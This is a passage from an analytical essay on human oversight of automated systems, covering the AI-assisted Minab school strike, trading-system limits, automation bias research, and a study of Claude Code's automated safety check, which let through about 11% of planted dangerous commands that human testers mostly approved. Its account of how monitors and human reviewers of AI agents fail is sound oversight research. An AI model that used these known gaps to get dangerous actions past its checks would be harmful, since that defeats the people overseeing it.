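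The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, according to the legal forum Just Security. By February 2026 public satellite images showed that civilians used the building, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, reportedly used those data to produce the strike coordinates without checking them against current images.

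There were at least two warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The people who approved the target therefore lacked information that someone in their own government had. The platform for developing targets also contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, staff repeatedly ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency". This suggests a separate problem of incentives, in which people had a reason to doubt the data and carried on.

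In March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the school strike, through a targeting mistake. The finding undercut President Trump's suggestion that Iran might be to blame. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility. In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that no missile had strayed from the base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

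The UN finding about the point of impact is compatible with the investigators' account, because officers can aim accurately at a building they have misidentified. Whether the mistake was excusable is harder to settle. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. On the reported facts, that argument seems strong, since checking recent images would have taken little effort.

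The part AI played is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Press accounts also conflict over the role of Claude, the Anthropic model built into Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* cautions that AI gets blamed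 even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, an officer approved a target that a database had mislabelled for about a decade, and the approval step did not catch the error. That officer would resemble the person in Article 36's example who presses a button when a computer prompts them. Whether the officer exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement under the American standard depends on what they saw and what they could have checked, neither of which is publicly known.

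Humans have this fault too. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, using little or no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later inquiries blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He thinks AI that copies current military tasks can speed up that error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

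US military analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the relevant intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). Sources told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, and that its findings, submitted in April, needed further work because the failures went back years.

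In July Senator Tim Kaine asked the Defense Secretary what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why the school stayed on the list for years after a warning. His letter set a deadline of 14 August (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent on the Minab target, what Maven displayed, or whether the officer who approved the target could see the date of the images.

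### Limits built into trading systems

Trading regulators have largely stopped expecting a person to judge each order. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after that year's flash crash. The rule requires brokers with access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set limits on price and size. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

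The EU's rules are more specific. Since 2018, Article 17 of its MiFID II directive and Regulation 2017/589 have applied to firms that trade by algorithm. A firm's software must check each order against price bands and maximum values and volumes before sending it, and must cap the number of messages sent to the exchange. The firm must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

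Under the EU regulation, someone designated by senior management must still authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. A person therefore decides whether the system may start or restart, and the software enforces the limits while it runs. Developers of AI agents must similarly choose which actions to block automatically.

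### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One morning in 2012 its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

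The trouble began when a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The installation had started on 27 July. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

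At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending small orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that those orders were complete, but the information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

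Senior staff at Knight noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, did not display limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when volumes were high. The account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. It had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together. At the average pace, the orders would have passed the limit in about a second.

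Technicians then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

The staff at Knight were watching, had good reason to want the trading to stop, and could presumably have cut the connection. They lacked epistemic access, one of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, because they did not know what was wrong or which action would end it.

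The SEC lists several controls that might have helped. A second technician could have spotted the missed server, and Knight could have included the emails in its monitoring. The router also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. But the most important gap was that the firm's capital limits were not linked to its orders. The other measures would have caught this particular mistake, whereas an automatic block at those limits would have contained the loss whatever the cause.

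The market access rule had applied to Knight since July 2011. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in live trading, and it fixed only that problem. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. This is weaker than what the rule requires, and he did not notice the difference. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

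### What each kind of standard can prove

A firm can test a trading limit in advance by sending an oversized order through a copy of the system and checking whether the system blocks it. After an incident, the firm can check the logs to see whether the limit held. Such a test establishes only whether the limit works. A firm can still make foolish trades within its limits. The test also doesn't establish whether someone chose sensible limits and connected them to every system that sends orders, which is where Knight's compliance staff went wrong.

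"Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" cover questions that no numerical limit can settle, such as whether a building is a school. Compliance with these standards is much harder to prove than compliance with a numerical limit. A signature shows only that someone approved the strike. To show that the person exercised judgement, a military would need a record of what the officer saw, how old the information was, what else they checked and how often they rejected a proposed target. Militaries have good reasons not to publish such records during a war, but an inspector or a congressional committee could still read them.

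In both cases a system produced warnings that people were free to ignore. Knight's staff left 97 emails unread, and the staff who prepared targets in Iran reportedly passed over alerts about old intelligence. A trading regulator would probably require an alert about old intelligence to block the target until someone had recorded a check against recent images. Commanders would object that this delays urgent strikes, and that objection is reasonable for a missile launcher about to fire. But the strike on the school could have waited for the check, because the school had stood in the same place for ten years. The block would not have guaranteed that the officer looked at the new images properly, but it would at least have put them on the screen.

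## Whether a reviewer will catch errors

A trading limit either blocks an oversized order or doesn't, but a reviewer stops some errors, misses others and sometimes rejects correct outputs. A reviewer's performance therefore depends on both the catch rate, which is the share of errors they stop, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they reject. Suppose a benefits system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% stops 30 of those errors, but if they also reject 2% of the 950 correct decisions, they add 19 new ones. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions then reduces the number of wrong ones only from 50 to 39.

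If the system is wrong in a share *m* of cases, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of final decisions that are wrong is *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*f*. This assumes that an override always turns a wrong output into a right one or the reverse, as it does for yes-or-no decisions. Few organisations know *c* or *f* for their own reviewers, but they can make a first guess from research in other settings if they allow for the differences.

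### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the difficulty of catching errors comes from the job itself. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate industrial plants and aircraft because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the computer and stepping in when it fails.

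Bainbridge found it ironic that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had little practice. Manual operators might come in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the state of the process, and someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds lacks that knowledge. Because the most successful automated systems rarely need a person to step in, they may need the most spending on operator training.

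The paper is a short argument with few measurements. Case review is easier in one respect, because the reviewer of a benefits file has time to think. But the irony about checking still applies fully. A council that buys a scoring tool because its caseworkers judge inconsistently then relies on their judgement to tell when the tool is wrong.

### Deferring to wrong advice

In ordinary work nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so researchers often plant errors to measure automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered the original advice, and the other half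 were offered advice in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored their reasoning at 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it would average about 28 points per case.

Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with none. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a little, but wrong advice clearly still misled physicians. In a later trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral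 Nudges*, cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured resistance to wrong advice more directly. They had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw the answer of an AI assistant, CORA, with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%).

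In most of the other 17, physicians thought that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer. They kept their own answer in only 8 of the 23 decisions where they thought this, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought no source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have read the sources generously. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects links to sources to make reviewers more sceptical.

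Anchoring is the related habit of staying close to the first answer one sees. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

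Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's doesn't always stop them from giving up correct answers. Physicians in the CORA study committed first and still gave up correct answers, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the machine's opinion first also doesn't necessarily cancel its benefit. In a 2026 trial summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI outperformed doctors with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

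### Fading attention and rare errors

In Norman Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a moving pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that, so their performance fell early and then levelled off. Bainbridge cited experiments Mackworth published in 1950 when writing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which is somewhat too strong. Giving people something to do doesn't always keep them attentive. Bainbridge noted that operators who must keep a log can copy down readings without taking them in.

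People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they are paying attention. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Karla Evans and colleagues found the same problem in clinical work in a study published in 2013. They added known cancers to ordinary breast screening work, and radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when the same images formed a test set in which half the cases were cancers.

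The better the system, the rarer its errors and the harder they are to catch. If a system errs once in 200 cases, a reviewer who handles 50 files a day meets one error every four days. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who received altered advice each met three errors in 75 minutes. Reviewers may well do worse in ordinary work than such experiments suggest.

Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments in their latest reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become lenient. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they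 did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, it was sensible to approve more and comment less.

### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. In one setting, the agent asks its user for permission before it runs a command. In another, called auto mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, compared the two in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its announcement making auto mode the standard setting for most subscribers.

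A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

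The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check had let through. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The overlap suggests that a person adds little as a backup to an automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and testers stopped 6 of those, about 5%. Adding every tester's refusals to the check's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Testers did worse on the commands the check missed than on the rest, perhaps because those were harder for anyone to spot.

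Some features of the setting probably lowered the testers' catch rate. They weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that it could do no harm. The prompts also interrupted the task they thought they were there to do. Other features probably raised the rate, since people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a dangerous command may look routine in real work. Nobody knows the net effect, so the 13.6% figure can't predict how well a nurse who checks doses or an official who checks benefit claims would catch errors.

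The fall over the session should carry over better, because the setting was equally artificial throughout. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who had already reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side of this comparison, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

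Willison (2026), a developer discussing the study in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. But he points out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if reviewers pay far more attention when the damage would be real, and the experiment could not test whether they do.

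### Loss of skill

Someone who has done a job by hand knows what a mistake in it looks like. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

A Polish study published in 2025 suggested that even established skills might fade quickly. It covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI in the three months after.

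In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) urges caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and in how often they were sedated. The analysis adjusted for such differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues had 13 doctors in Norway perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed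 significantly from the first phase to the last.

The two results may both be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, and much of the software's benefit in an earlier trial came from finding small adenomas. A decline limited to the smallest polyps would show up in the Polish figures but not in the Norwegian ones. The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a moderate decline. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

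*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities its overseers need. That is a reasonable worry over years of use, especially for people who never learned to do the work unaided. The colonoscopy studies, which covered months or a few years, don't establish that a trained person loses much in that time.

### Frequent overrides that missed the discrimination

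Reviewers can also fail when they override the algorithm constantly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

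A third of the professionals chose alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, as people were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. But even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

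How often people override an AI therefore doesn't prove whether they are really overseeing it or just rubber-stamping its recommendations. These professionals often overrode the AI, but they did not single out the discriminatory recommendations. They had little reason to, because most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether or not it discriminated. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

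### People and AI together

Most of these experiments test one weakness at a time. To measure how people and AI perform together overall, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published up to mid-2023 in a 2024 study. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but where the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. People seem to be good at judging when to trust an AI mainly in tasks they already do better than it does.

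Later medical trials with stronger models fit that pattern fairly well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial, physicians using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. The 2026 trial of first and second opinions found clear gains over conventional resources, but again no clear advantage over the AI alone.

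Results look better in image reading. In the Swedish mammography trial MASAI, with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms were no more likely, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The software sorted the images by risk, and only the highest-risk group went to two radiologists. In effect, it showed radiologists where to look, rather than leaving them to notice when it was wrong. The trial measured the whole screening process, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

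### Reviewers who corrected the machine

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, making some of the scores too high or too low. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

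They had several things that Anthropic's testers lacked. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had formed a view from evidence independent of the score. Deciding on the call was their main task rather than an interruption to it, and a mistake could leave a child in danger. The tool was fairly new, and many of them had done the work without it. Even so, Virginia Eubanks, who studied the same county for her book *Automating Inequality*, described staff who felt tempted to move their own estimates towards the tool's.

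Access to independent evidence seems to be the most useful predictor of a reviewer's catch rate. It would explain why the dermatologists held firm when CORA's sources did not support its answer. The officers who approved the Minab target apparently had only a file that repeated the database's mistake. But independent evidence isn't enough by itself, since the physicians in Pakistan had the full case description and still followed bad advice.

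How rarely AI assistance makes reviewers less accurate is weak evidence of how often they catch its errors. In a randomised trial of software for diagnosing lung tissue, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy dropped after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6%. That percentage includes observations in which the software was right, so careless pathologists would produce an equally low figure if the software hardly ever erred.

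### Must a high-stakes tool be clearly better than people?

Drawing on research on complacency, John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people watch an unreliable tool closely but relax once it is right most of the time, and that neither training nor expertise reliably prevents this. Their inattention does little harm if the tool is nearly perfect, because there is almost nothing left to catch. It is dangerous when the tool is good enough for people to trust but still wrong fairly often. Zerilli and colleagues therefore concluded that organisations should not normally use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient person. They allow for splitting a decision so that software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly. They also accept, with caution, an obviously imperfect tool as an extra opinion for someone who still makes the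 whole decision.

The formula at the start of this section supports part of the argument, that a better tool can lead to worse decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but its reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. Ignoring false alarms, the share of cases in which an error gets through rises from 4% to 4.8%.

The same formula also shows where the rule is too strict. Suppose a tool is wrong in 12% of cases and staff are wrong in 10%. With a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the tool and its reviewer together are wrong in about 7% of cases, fewer than the staff alone. With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, they are wrong in about 11%, and the office should not have bought the tool. Zerilli's rule compares the tool alone with an unaided person, so it leaves out how the tool and its reviewers perform together,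 which is what matters.

Complacency isn't always the main problem either. Chanda and colleagues' results imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who used it. The physicians failed to adopt its correct answer in 61 decisions where they had initially been wrong, and gave up a right answer in 17 where CORA was wrong. They would have scored higher by copying every answer CORA gave. On Zerilli's view, this supports letting such a tool decide alone, at least on exam-style questions like these.

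A tool can also be better than people by the wrong measure. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI for lending was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. A bank choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the generic one, which discriminated. A tool that is "clearly better" than people may still not be good enough. The automated check in Claude Code did much better than the testers but still let through one dangerous command in nine.

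An organisation that has not measured its reviewers' catch rate should still assume by default that it is close to zero. Like Ben Green's proposal, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to cite the reviewer as a safeguard. The organisation should then ask whether it would accept the tool's decisions with nobody checking them. If not, it can still use the tool for decisions where a mistake does less harm. Zerilli and colleagues describe how New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to let software accept straightforward claims but never decline one. If nobody checked its decisions, the agency might pay some claims it should have refused, but no injured person would lose a payment because of the software.

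## Whether anyone can understand the system well enough

When a reviewer can't tell that an output is wrong, the remedy depends on what makes the system hard to understand. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes. The system's owner may keep its workings secret, the reviewer may lack the technical expertise to follow them, or the machine learning model may resist explanation even by experts. Two other causes can defeat a reviewer even when every component is simple and public. Outputs may arrive too fast or in too large a volume for anyone to keep up, and some failures arise only when several systems interact.

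### Which obstacles can be removed, and at what cost

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because somebody already has the information. Australia's health department could publish the missing equations of its aged care algorithm at any time. Owners usually object that competitors would copy the system or that people would game it. Gaming is a serious worry for a fraud detector, because a fraudster who knew the thresholds could work out how much to steal without being flagged. Showing the workings only to reviewers and inspectors meets most of these objections, but the public then has to trust the inspectors.

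Fixing a lack of expertise means paying for staff and training. *Transparent to whom* argues that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they are shown. A council gains little from obtaining a supplier's full source code if it employs nobody who can read it. For a system used in child protection, it may need two people, since few understand both statistics and child protection.

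Even experts cannot understand some models. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) calls a model transparent when a person can work through its calculation, explain each part and follow how it reaches a decision. A short formula that adds up weighted factors meets this definition, but a neural network with billions of parameters does not, even if its owner publishes them all. An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as income and age. If so, a lender may lose very little accuracy by using one. For photographs or free text, usually no simple model performs nearly as well, so the organisation has to rely on explanations produced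 after the fact.

An AI agent's record can contain its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and its exchanges with other software, and parts of this may change or disappear as it runs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. They also say experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. An organisation can slow the agent down or give it less to do, but it then gets less of the work it bought the system for.

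Interaction is the most expensive obstacle, because the systems involved may belong to different owners and each may work exactly as intended.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered within about 20 minutes. No news explained these moves. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, released their main findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the documents. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account at length and test part of it against records of every trade in the E-mini, the contract at the centre of the crash. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

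At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that followed a simple rule, selling at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. According to the official report, the company had made a sale at least as large in the previous 12 months using methods that did consider price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for this one.

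High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. They seldom hold much for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their net purchases were only about 200. The selling rule based its sales on total volume, which included this churning as well as real demand. As a hypothetical example, suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute and the rule sells 900 in the next. If the programs then raise volume to 30,000 by trading the same contracts among themselves, the rule sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared.

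By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a cascade of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a preset range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

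The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual stocks kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture, which had just traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange, rejected the emphasis on one seller. In a statement the day after the report, it called the sale a legitimate hedge and pointed out that it made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall (CME Group, 2010). The company had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the figure is not in dispute. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because short-term traders inflated total sales by passing the same contracts back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency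 traders and other short-term intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts during the four days studied. An order to sell 75,000 was therefore far larger than these traders could be expected to absorb.

US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who admitted using a program to place large sell orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders on display on the day of the crash and contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. The program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. They found almost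 no relationship between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements, and they consider the official explanation sufficient. Sarao's admission came later that year, but it is much stronger evidence of what he did than of its effect on the market.

Another account, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, focuses on the traders who normally keep the prices of near-identical products in line by buying in one market and selling in another. If they stop, a large seller can rely only on buyers in its own market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen argues that this link between markets deserves closer monitoring as an early warning.

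Even the pause may have contributed less to the recovery than it is credited with. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades reached the market with growing delays as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labelling those trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The researchers left open whether traders returned because they could trust the data again or whether the pause allowed the feed to be corrected.

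### Why inspecting each program would have missed it

A careful inspector who examined every program the day before the crash might have objected to the selling rule's obvious weakness, its lack of a price limit. But CME Group considered the sale consistent with normal practice, and the harm the rule could do depended on how other traders' programs would respond to it. The high-frequency programs would have looked even safer. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between those traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. An inspector who watched those programs on an ordinary day would have described their behaviour correctly without learning anything about the crash.

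Testing the programs together would have had a better chance of revealing the risk of a crash. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, a large sale can cause a crash without any news, and the risk grows with the ratio of high-frequency traders to investors who trade on what shares are worth. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they note that analysts still lack the specifications of the programs active that day.

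People could design the five-second pause without such knowledge because they only had to recognise that a price was moving too far on too few orders.

### Networks of AI agents

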